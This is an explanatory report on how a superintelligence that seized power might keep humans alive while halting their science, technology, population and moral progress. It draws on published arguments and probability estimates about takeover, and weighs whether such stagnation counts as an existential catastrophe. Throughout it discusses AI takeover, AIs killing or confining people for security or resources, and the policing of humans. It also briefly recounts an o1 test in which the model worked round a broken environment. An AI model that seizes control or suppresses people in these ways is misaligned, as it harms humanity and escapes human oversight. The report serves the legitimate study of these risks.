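# Human development frozen under AI custody: what is lost if science, moral progress and growth end

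## What does it mean for an AI to freeze human development?

AI custody is a lasting state in which humans survive only within limits that a more powerful AI, or group of AIs, sets and enforces. That AI or group is called the custodian. Writers usually picture it as a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, so the people under it have no realistic way to outwit it or switch it off. Custody could be cruel or very pleasant. It could also bring frozen development, a lasting halt to growth in one or more of human knowledge, technology, population, capacities and moral understanding.

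Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the literature consists of scenarios, arguments about what one would have reason to do, and a few probability estimates that their authors describe as rough. Much of it appeared in forum posts and comments.

### How custody could arise

Accounts of AI freezing human development usually begin with a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, defines a takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as an event in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He calls AIs misaligned if they act egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them. He excludes cases in which AIs buy their power from humans through deals they largely honour.

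Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for material. But he estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a tiny motive might therefore be enough for them to spare people. The AIs might care a little about people, or they might expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation they meet later, to reward them for keeping humans alive.

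An AI that cares only slightly about humans would keep them alive but perhaps do little more for them. It might give up a billionth of its resources for them and still refuse to let them settle other stars or run a laboratory that might build its rival. Custody becomes possible when an AI cares enough to keep people alive but not enough to let them grow. Writers disagree about whether it would need to hold them back at all.

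Control can also pass to AIs without a coup. The essay *Keep the Future Human* describes a race between companies in which AI replaces people in the economy, in thinking and in decisions because it is faster, smarter and cheaper, and eventually controls civilisation. Humans might also create their custodian on purpose. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches twelve possible aftermaths of the race to build superintelligence. In one variant, the designers of a friendly AI instruct it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. The AI does this by confining them to a large zoo-like "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

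### Five things a custodian can stop

Knowledge is what people have collectively found out, and technology is what they can make and do with it. Population is the number of people. Capacities are what one person's body and mind can do, including how long the person can live, how much they can remember, and whether their mind can be uploaded, which means copying the relevant structure of the brain and running it as software. Moral understanding is people's grasp of what is right and what is valuable. It grows, for example, when a society that kept slaves comes to understand why that was wrong.

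Any of these can stop while others carry on. Japan's population has been shrinking for years, but Japanese science continues. In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" scenario, some humans set up zones that ban enhanced bodies and any machine with human-level intelligence or above. The residents keep the capacities they evolved with, and they understand little of what the more intelligent minds outside are doing. Their technology still improves, because they copy whatever outside inventions they can understand and reproduce.

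Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario has a different mix of progress and stagnation. A single superintelligence runs the world for human happiness. It cures every disease and provides superb technology, but it also limits how many children people have. Residents can spend a week studying the ultimate laws of physics, but the AI discovered those laws, and Tegmark remarks that there is no real point in people doing science because the AI already has the answers. People can still learn, but they no longer make discoveries. The AI also runs religious sectors and strictly enforces their rules, so a fixed moral code can exist alongside medicine that repairs bodies with nanotechnology.

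Conversely, moral understanding could, at least in theory, keep growing while technology is frozen. In "reversion", another of the twelve, robots remove all modern technology and thwart every attempt to document or rebuild it, and the survivors farm with early medieval tools. A farmer there could still work out that a village custom is unjust. It is much harder to say whether moral understanding would keep growing for long among people whose material life never changes.

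### Halts, slowdowns and ceilings

Slower growth and no growth can look alike for a lifetime, but they differ enormously after that. If technology improves by a steady fraction *g* each year, it takes about ln(*M*)/*g* years to become *M* times better. A thousandfold improvement takes roughly 350 years at 2 percent a year and roughly 3,500 years at 0.2 percent, and it never happens at zero. In a slowdown, people lose the benefits they would have had during the delay, but in a halt they lose everything above the level at which it began.

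People who progress too slowly to protect themselves from a natural catastrophe in time lose as much as people whose progress has stopped. Tegmark points out that the warming Sun will boil off the Earth's liquid water in about a billion years, and that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten any low-technology civilisation well before then.

A long pause differs from a permanent freeze. In Tegmark's "Reversion" scenario, the ruling AI destroys itself in a thermonuclear explosion, leaving no one to enforce its rules. Tegmark thinks the scheme would give humanity over a millennium free of worries about AI, but doubts that anyone could extend it indefinitely without humanity either returning to high technology or dying out. An AI that stayed in control would prevent the return to high technology.

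Growth may also stop because a civilisation has reached physical limits, such as the speed of light, which apply whoever governs it. If humanity stopped growing at those limits, no one would have frozen it. An AI custodian that freezes development stops it below what people could otherwise achieve. In principle, one can distinguish the two cases by asking whether growth would resume if the custodian were gone.

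The people inside may be unable to run that test. Tegmark's "protector god" hides so well that many humans doubt it exists, and he notes that it may hold back human technology to keep its own far enough ahead to avoid detection. Generations of engineers could mistake its interference for ordinary technical difficulty. The dictator's case is difficult for a different reason. That AI forbids almost no research except building a rival, but discovery still stops because nothing is left to discover.

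### The gatekeeper and the zookeeper

Two of Tegmark's scenarios make useful reference pictures, because the restriction falls in such different places.

The gatekeeper is a superintelligence that humans build with the sole goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Tegmark imagines it starting with the least intrusive surveillance it can devise and spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers go ahead anyway, it discourages them, then distracts them, then sabotages their work, for instance by using nanotechnology to erase their progress from their brains and computers. It does not interfere in anything else. People under a gatekeeper may have as many children as they like, merge with machines, employ robots slightly less intelligent than themselves and argue freely about ethics. It would not even stop them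 from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct.

Yet Tegmark's own summary table describes technological progress under the gatekeeper as "forever stymied", which sounds like a far wider ban. The two descriptions are consistent only if a great deal of technology depends on superintelligence, the one forbidden invention. For example, he says that if spreading life through the cosmos requires a superintelligence's help, the gatekeeper might leave humans forever trapped in the Solar System. Human enhancement would also be limited. Tegmark observes elsewhere that an uploaded person might scale up their own mind until it could improve itself without limit, so a gatekeeper that kept to its goal would have to stop people before that point. The gatekeeper therefore blocks the creation of superintelligence by any route, along with whatever only a superintelligence could provide. Nobody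 yet knows how much technology that second restriction would rule out.

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He expects it to maintain at least a minimal breeding population and meet their most basic needs by keeping them fed, healthy, safe and stimulated enough to be interesting to watch. He adds that zoos today aim to please human visitors more than pandas, so the humans should not expect lives as good as the AI could give them.

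He never mentions a ban on science, but the zookeeper hardly needs one, because it decides how many people exist, what space they have and what materials reach them. It can hold the population at whatever number it prefers. Technology stops because captives cannot mine, manufacture or build at scale, and they would need the same missing tools to improve the human body. Particle physics experiments would be impossible, but captives could still prove theorems in number theory with little more than patience and something to write on. Moral argument needs even less. A thoughtful captive could in principle understand justice better than anyone alive now, but would have almost no opportunity to act on that understanding.

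A gatekeeper AI can stop a great deal while most people barely notice, and its effects on knowledge and technology are the hardest to estimate. Everyone would notice the restrictions imposed by a zookeeper AI, but it is unclear how much people could still achieve intellectually in confinement.

### How likely is survival?

All of this assumes that some humans survive, and informed writers disagree sharply about whether any would. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. It could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun, and losing the Sun would freeze the Earth. Humans might also build another superintelligence. When a commenter pressed him on milder outcomes, Soares described humanity as "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level" and said he gave this low probability,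 without giving a number. He also did not claim high confidence that humans would get nothing, and allowed for a small future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky take the same position in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that survival is technically possible but call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying beneath Soares's post, thought billions of deaths reasonably likely after a takeover but put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99. His main reason was that an AI would gain perhaps one part in a billion, or one in a trillion, by killing people for resources, so even a faint preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain.

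Greenblatt breaks his estimate down further than the others do. His latest figures, given in Redwood Research's notes, all assume that a takeover has happened. He puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 percent. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 points of that, killing in the course of winning or holding power for around 5, and an active wish to kill people, or to do something as bad to them, for about 4. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects some 35 percent of people to die on average, which brings the expected share of living people who die to slightly over half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He had earlier put the chance of extinction at one in three, in a comment under Soares's post.

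These are guesses combined with other guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. By his definition, AIs hold effectively all power after a takeover, so they could freeze the survivors' development, but his 75 percent is not the probability that they would. One commenter in the same thread expected humans to end up with a small share of resources and thought that an AI could spare them both confinement and low technology with little sacrifice.

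A borderline case is a future in which an AI ends humanity without killing anyone. Greenblatt's earlier odds did not count it as killing if the AI lets everyone live out a normal human lifespan but does not continue human civilisation after that. No one would die early in that future, but humanity would be gone in a little over a century. His newer notes define extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, with an exception for people who make an informed decision to stop. A custodian that gently prevented all births would seem to meet that definition without harming any living person. Tegmark's "descendants" scenario is a cheerful version, in which each person raises a charming robot child, a worldwide one-child policy phases humans out, and the last generation feels like the luckiest that ever lived. If anything is wrong with such an ending,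 it is almost entirely the loss of what would have come afterwards.

Intuitions about the comfortable cases vary. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked readers for the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. One option described an AI that takes control without bloodshed and prevents rival AIs and human settlement of space "in a light touch way", while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents, a very small and non-random sample, did not regard disempowerment as doom. One dissenter argued that such a future would greatly reduce the expected value of the long term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

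We can test that reasoning by granting the majority every assumption they might ask for. The takeover killed nobody. People are healthy, safe and well fed, the AI has left their minds alone, and their descendants will live equally well for as long as the AI lasts. How much have they lost if neither they nor anyone after them can ever advance beyond what people had already achieved?

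## Is permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom puts permanent stagnation in the same class as extinction because of how he defines existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as the threat of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome when it happens, and it need not involve any deaths.

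He reached that conclusion by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. His worst category, "terminal", covers both death and irreversible damage that radically reduces people's chances of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, his examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. For a whole people, they are genocide and permanent enslavement. A global dark age or a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible but "endurable", because humanity could recover.

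On this scheme, a frozen humanity resembles the prisoner serving life, but only in having lost its future. The prisoner also suffers from the confinement, whereas the people in this scenario live well.

### Crunch or shriek?

Bostrom divides existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives than ours. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

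Bostrom calls permanently halted technology a "crunch" and lists several ways it might come about, including the exhaustion of easily mined resources after a collapse and posthumanity being too difficult to reach. The cause closest to AI custody is a misguided world government that stops progress and uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs and did not want them to dominate people's thinking.

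He also considered almost exactly the case of a custodian AI, in a footnote to his list of crunches. Suppose that a badly programmed superintelligence decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom replies that the AI would have to be so limited that it did not itself count as a form of posthumanity. Otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. (The printed note has "whimper" where the argument seems to need "crunch", which is probably a slip.)

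An AI that can control a whole species forever does not sound limited, so by this test most custodians would produce shrieks. Yet Bostrom describes posthuman beings as something that "we might one day be able to become", which is an odd description of a machine that humans built by mistake and that then locked them in. Whether the outcome is a crunch or a shriek depends on whether the AI counts as humanity's successor or as an obstacle to humanity.

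### Who has to reach technological maturity?

Bostrom revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), replacing posthumanity as the dividing line with technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest levels that could feasibly be reached. This test is better in one respect, because it does not require anyone to judge which beings are "posthuman".

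| Class | What happens | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | *Unrecovered collapse*: much of today's capability disappears for good. *Plateauing*: progress levels off far below maturity. *Recurrent collapse*: collapse and recovery alternate without end |
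| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | *Unconsummated realization*: mature technology yields little of the value it could. *Ephemeral realization*: a good start that cannot last |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them | None |

If "humanity" means human beings, AI custody easily counts as permanent stagnation. A custodian that held people at roughly today's level would produce a plateau. A permanent version of Tegmark's "reversion" scenario, in which people farm with medieval tools, would be an unrecovered collapse. Recurrent collapse is also conceivable, if an AI let societies build for a few centuries and destroyed them whenever they came near a forbidden invention.

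Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a superintelligence built on Earth may well qualify. While the humans stagnate, the AI may spread through the galaxy with technology as good as physics permits. Earth-originating intelligent life would then have reached technological maturity, so the outcome would count as flawed realization instead of permanent stagnation, even though the humans' lives would be the same. If the AI is instead Tegmark's gatekeeper, which does nothing except prevent another superintelligence, and it never uses its abilities to build anything, then arguably neither it nor the humans reach maturity. The outcome is then permanent stagnation whether or not the AI counts as Earth-originating intelligent life.

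A third possibility is that no existential catastrophe has occurred. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that replacing humans with another dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers are also intelligent and sentient. She adds that even replacement by a non-sentient AI might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. By the same reasoning, the future as a whole could still be very good even if an AI civilisation full of flourishing minds kept a few billion humans permanently at a twentieth-century level of development.

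Greaves takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. A custodian with no experiences would not belong to humanity in her sense, however advanced it was, so its technological maturity would not be humanity's. Whether the humans' freeze counts as stagnation or as flawed realization would then depend on whether the custodian can feel anything, which nobody currently knows how to establish.

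So whether a freeze is an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the AI does with the rest of the universe, which people in its custody might be unable to observe. We also can't judge what those people have lost from the label "existential catastrophe", because their loss is the same whether the galaxy outside is full of happy machines or empty.

### Is a comfortable freeze a dystopia?

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: nobody (undesired),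 some (enforced) or most (desired).

If a custodian destroyed civilisation and kept the survivors as farmers or exhibits, the result would be an unrecoverable collapse. Ord's scheme has no separate category for a plateau, so every other kind of custody has to be a dystopia. If only the humans' wishes count, and none of them want it, the dystopia is undesired. If the custodian counts as an inhabitant, it looks more like an enforced dystopia, since somebody wants it and has the power to impose it. It could also become a desired one. A few generations after the takeover, most people might prefer the AI's rule to anything they could imagine running themselves. The only dissenters would then be people who remembered, or had read about, their ancestors' plans.

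A world of healthy people with good food and long holidays could be called terrible only by comparison with better possible futures. A classical utilitarian, who judges a future by its total happiness, might say that most of the achievable value would still be missing even if everyone lived forever as well as the most fortunate people in rich countries do today. Many people would not call that a dystopia. They disagree with the utilitarian about how much the unrealised value matters, and calling the outcome a dystopia does not resolve that disagreement.

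Ord focuses on humanity, but according to the post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he says he does not mean to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. Greaves notes that Ord, like Bostrom, intends "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*, so the puzzle about the AI's own achievements comes up for his definition too.

### When is the loss permanent?

A freeze need not last forever to be permanent, only as long as humans do. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth through mass surveillance, with no chance of escape. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They argue that most of the damage happened when the regime took power, because from then on extinction was only a matter of time.

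In their second, harder case, the regime takes over but people have a slight chance of escaping one day. If this isn't an existential catastrophe, the category leaves out a kind of event that people should try hard to prevent. If it is one and people do escape, the supposedly permanent loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. By this definition, the takeover is one catastrophe, and losing the chance of escape later would be another, because most of the remaining value would go with it. They call the opposite kind of event, such as an actual escape, an existential eucatastrophe.

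Greaves reaches a similar conclusion by testing two definitions of "potential". She rejects defining it as the best future that remains possible, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow, for example, would not reduce potential in this sense. She also rejects defining it as the value we should expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. That definition assumes good behavior, but dictatorships worry us because we do not expect humanity to behave well in them.

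That second objection is weaker for an AI custodian than for a human dictator. A dictator is part of humanity and could step down, so humanity would be free if everyone acted as well as possible. People held captive by a superintelligence could all act as well as possible and still not be free. The definition would then count the freeze as a destruction of potential, unless "humanity" includes the AI, which could also choose to step down.

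Greaves defines existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, so she has to decide whose probabilities to use. In a case she calls *Secret lock-in*, an AI-backed dictatorship takes over and only its inner circle knows that the takeover is irreversible. If we measure a catastrophe by how much bleaker the future looks once people learn the truth, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the discovery did no harm. Greaves therefore judges an event by what it would cause. Learning about a lock-in does not cause it, so the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes power. People under Tegmark's hidden "protector god" may never learn that anyone took over, so on this account their freeze could be an existential catastrophe that no human ever notices.

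A related problem arises for people born into custody. Any reasonable forecast they make already includes the freeze, so it seems to take nothing away from the future they expect. Greaves suggests judging a past event by the probabilities that held before it happened. For the captives' grandchildren, the right comparison is then with the future their grandparents could have expected before the freeze.

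A temporary freeze, like the one in "reversion", loses much less than a permanent one. If humans still had millions of years ahead once the AI was gone, the loss would be a small part of the total, though people who lived and died during the freeze would see it differently. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then an eighty-year delay before the transition to posthumanity is already a disaster, because nearly all of them will be dead by then. He left open whether we should define "desirable" that way.

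### When is it drastic?

Greaves gives the word "large" a precise place in her definition. Let *N* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *F* its expected value once the freeze begins, and *X* its value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The freeze is an existential catastrophe if

*N* − *F* > *α*(*N* − *X*),

where *α* is some large fraction. She thinks that 90 percent would do and that 50 percent would also be reasonable. Painless extinction serves as the zero point, so that it makes sense to talk about losing a fraction of the future's value.

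Whether a permanent freeze is an existential catastrophe depends on how well humanity would otherwise have done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 1,000 units, a comfortable freeze 120, and extinction 0. If a free humanity had a nine in ten chance of flourishing and would otherwise die out, the expected value of its future, *N*, is 900. The freeze then loses 780 of those units, or 87 percent, which meets the 50 percent threshold for a catastrophe but falls just short of the 90 percent one. If the chance of flourishing was only one in ten, *N* is 100, and the freeze is an improvement because it is worth 120.

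Bostrom's definition gives a steadier answer because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe, it compares our situation with the most optimistic future we could reach, and 120 is a drastic shortfall from 1,000 whatever the odds. An advocate of custody would want to use the expected-value definition and stress how dangerous freedom is, while a critic could accept that definition and dispute the odds. Both would be arguing about the probability of surviving without a custodian, which has nothing to do with how good life under one is.

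### Should stagnation be in the same category as extinction?

The usual objection to grouping stagnation with extinction is that extinction is obviously bad and stagnation isn't. Almost every moral outlook condemns an event that kills eight billion people. Calling a comfortable plateau a catastrophe requires a view about what humanity ought to become, and probably also the view, which most people don't hold, that it is very important for huge numbers of additional happy people to exist. If researchers put both outcomes under one heading, sceptics about the plateau may dismiss warnings about extinction too. A milder version would remove only plateaus and other comfortable outcomes from the category and keep collapse, since the survivors' lives would be wretched.

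Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, at first suggested reserving the term "existential risk" for extinction, partly because it is confusing to call something "terminal" when people survive it. Torres then returned to the broader usage because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit held that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying, because only extinction rules out every future civilisation. But a permanent regime can rule out a worthwhile future just as completely, and in either case no one can learn from the mistake and do better.

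This argument also shows what is wrong with the complaint. Almost everyone condemns the killing in extinction, but a disaster that killed 99 percent of people and left the rest to recover would involve nearly as much killing. Extinction differs because everything afterwards is lost, and moral theories disagree about that loss as much as they do about stagnation. Greaves says so directly. Extinction is enormously bad if we add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but it is much less clear what follows on "person-affecting" views, which care about making people better off and not about making more of them. Views that give strong priority to preventing suffering may not count extinction as a loss at all, and some writers think the end of humanity would be good on balance for other animals. She also mentions philosophers who find extinction terrible for reasons unrelated to total welfare.

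Some of these views could rank a freeze as worse than extinction. Someone who cares what happens to future people, but not whether they exist, might accept a last generation dying peacefully and still object to billions of people living without the cures that a free society would have found. Greaves notes that people who are untroubled by extinction will probably still want a word for some other disasters, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. They could not use her benchmark, however, because an event that is "about as bad as extinction" need not be bad at all to them.

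The complaint is right that real extinctions would nearly always involve mass killing, so people can oppose them without first agreeing about the far future, whereas opposing a peaceful freeze requires that agreement. This is a good reason to argue against the two separately, but it doesn't show that a freeze is less bad.

*Democratising Risk* goes further and argues that abstract definitions hide moral assumptions, which then influence which risks researchers study and what policies they recommend. It proposes studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence. This is partly feasible for custody, since people with different ethical views could agree that medicine has stopped improving or that the population has a fixed ceiling. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help much, because it would move the disagreement from which events qualify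 to how bad those events are.

Classing extinction and permanent stagnation together as existential catastrophes also creates a practical problem, because measures against extinction can make a freeze more likely. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give the example of advanced AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic but might also help a totalitarian regime identify whom to repress. They warn that if extinction and a lasting curtailment of technology are not fully equivalent, it would be a mistake to close off only a few direct routes to disaster. To judge whether such a system lowered "existential risk" overall, a government would need to know how bad a freeze is compared with extinction.

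## What would a custodian AI have to stop, and why?

An AI that spares humanity does not have to hold it back, so it would need a motive to freeze human development. Three are plausible. The AI might fear that humans will build a rival superintelligence (security). It might value humans in a particular state and want to keep them in it (preservation). Or it might be willing to keep people alive but not to use many resources on them (thrift). One AI could have all three motives, but each would lead it to stop different things.

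### Preservation

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would protect us the way people protect other species. Their main reason is that they expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own that include no wish to do so. But they also argue that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature would not be much comfort. People campaign to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice, and many would gladly wipe out malarial mosquitoes. Some insects lay their eggs inside living animals, and the larvae then eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people with advanced enough technology would leave those insects exactly as they are.

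People's wish to preserve nature competes with everything else they care about, and an AI's wish to preserve people would probably do the same. The AI might find some human states of mind as horrible as we find flesh-eating larvae. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it making a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said that humans who set out to preserve the environment might change it to suit their own taste. An AI that did this to us would end up with a facsimile of humanity, which he does not count as sparing us.

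A custodian that wanted to preserve people in a form it liked would have to stop them from changing. This motive could require broader restrictions than any other, because almost anything can change what people are like, as printing, contraception and the railway did. An AI that wanted people to stay as they were in 2030 might have to restrict new medicines, media, religions and ideas about justice.

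But an AI could want to preserve humanity without freezing it. Some ecologists protect the processes in a forest, including fire, and let the mix of species change. An AI that valued human history as a process would likewise want it to continue. The comparison with wildlife is also imperfect because a wasp can't say what it wants. An AI that cared about people's wishes as well as their existence could ask them whether they would mind losing music.

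An AI might also simply dislike change, a possibility Greenblatt mentions in his Redwood Research notes. He raises it as a reason AIs might not industrialise quickly, but an AI like that could object to human progress too.

### Thrift

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth alone just because there is so much energy elsewhere in the Solar System. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

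An AI would refuse to spare so little sunlight only if it pursued its goals relentlessly. Yudkowsky expects companies to build relentless AIs because they solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, started a new copy of the target and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make an AI persistent at a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want every last ray of sunlight, which depends on its goals.

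Keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than preserving the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Of the options Greenblatt compares, leaving the Earth's environment intact would take the most, which he estimates at under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth. The options that take fewer resources would also leave people with access to less of the physical world.

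A custodian that wanted to conserve resources would have a clear reason to limit population growth. If the population grew by 1 percent a year and each person used only 100 watts, people would need the Sun's entire output within about 3,400 years. But it would have hardly any reason to limit knowledge. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, draws about 200 megawatts at its peak, which is one four-thousandth of the power that eight billion human bodies use. An AI that was already feeding all those people would save comparatively little energy by closing CERN.

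People probably couldn't trade their way to a bigger budget. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries go on existing. It does not show that a superintelligence would gain more by trading with people than by using their sunlight for itself. Comparative advantage did not protect working horses when cars arrived. So the people in custody would have whatever the AI chose to give them.

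### Could humans build a rival?

Soares presents the security argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* as a reason for an AI to kill everyone, but we can turn it into an argument for a freeze by changing one premise. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stops them.
2. Humans alone are no match for a superintelligence, but a second superintelligence could be.
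3. The AI can make everything it builds strong enough to withstand a rival, monitor people so closely that every attempt fails, or kill them.
4. Killing them is easiest, partly because clever people would try to subvert the monitoring.
5. The AI does not care whether people live.

The premises imply that the AI kills everyone. But if premise 5 is false, and the AI would give up a few resources to keep people alive, it needs a way to make them harmless that also takes few resources. One obvious way is to take away their technology.

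The first premise is most plausible just after a takeover, when the engineers are still around and the chips are still installed, and less plausible once the AI owns every chip factory. The second also depends on timing. A new superintelligence would start with a few hidden computers against an opponent that controls the world's industry, and Soares claims only that it "could in principle be a problem".

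Christiano saw much less danger to the AI. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. He thought a weak AI might find this harder and might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless. Greenblatt makes a similar point about AIs that have taken over without gaining total dominance. If they are right, a freeze that an AI imposes for security would be harshest at first, and the reason for it would weaken as the AI grew stronger.

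### How much would it cost to police people?

A commenter told Soares that an AI could spare people both confinement and low technology using few of its resources. The commenter proposed giving each human several superintelligent AI police officers, who could also look after homes and run local infrastructure. Running them would take few resources compared with feeding the humans, and the total would be far less than a trillionth of what the AI has.

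If each person had five AI officers policing them, each as efficient as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, the officers would use about as much power as the person's own body. If each officer instead needed a kilowatt, roughly what a powerful AI chip draws today, policing eight billion people would take 40 terawatts. That is about twice what the world economy uses now, but only a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

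So the reliability of the police matters much more than their cost. Let *b* be the value that the AI places on letting people develop, as a fraction of all its resources. Let *c* be the extra cost of policing a developing society instead of a frozen one, *p* the extra probability that a rival gets through, and *d* the fraction of its resources that the AI would then lose. It will allow development if

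*b* > *c* + *p* × *d*.

Suppose that *b* is a billionth and *c* a tenth of a trillionth. If a rival would take everything (*d* = 1), the police must add less than about a one in a billion chance of failure. If a rival could take only a thousandth of what the AI has, the limit rises to about one in a million. Christiano's guess would meet either limit, though nobody knows whether supervision could stay that good for millions of years.

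The commenter's reply shows that a security-minded AI could avoid a freeze using few resources, but not that it would choose to. If *b* is zero, the AI will choose whichever arrangement is even slightly safer or takes slightly fewer resources, and a frozen society is easier to watch because something like a chip factory stands out among medieval farms. Security therefore leads to a general freeze mainly when an AI wants people to stay alive but does not care at all what they do with their lives.

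### Which fields would it restrict?

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means in a world like ours, where states can't reliably prevent crimes in advance, no one can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He distinguishes four ways such a world could be vulnerable. He does not discuss custody, so the application of his types to it in the last column of the table is this report's own.

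| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What a custodian might worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | AI that a small team can build, engineered pathogens, self-copying nanotechnology |
| Type-2a | Powerful groups can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it | A cold war in which it is safe to strike first | Large AI projects, weapons in space, very large energy sources |
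| Type-2b | Many people each do slight damage, and it adds up to devastation | Much worse global warming | Growth in population and energy use |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | AI training or extreme physics with unforeseen results |

A custodian wouldn't have to ban everything in the last column, because it can supply the policing and government that Bostrom's default world lacks. It could handle Type-2b problems with quotas and guarantee that no country would gain by attacking another. Bostrom also notes that a vulnerability can close when someone invents a good enough defence. An AI with excellent vaccines and air filters might let people study dangerous viruses that, without them, we would be wise to lock away.

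But over 99 percent of people strongly oppose the acts that Bostrom's police most need to prevent, whereas plenty of decent people, some of them excellent engineers, would want to overthrow a custodian AI that ruled them.

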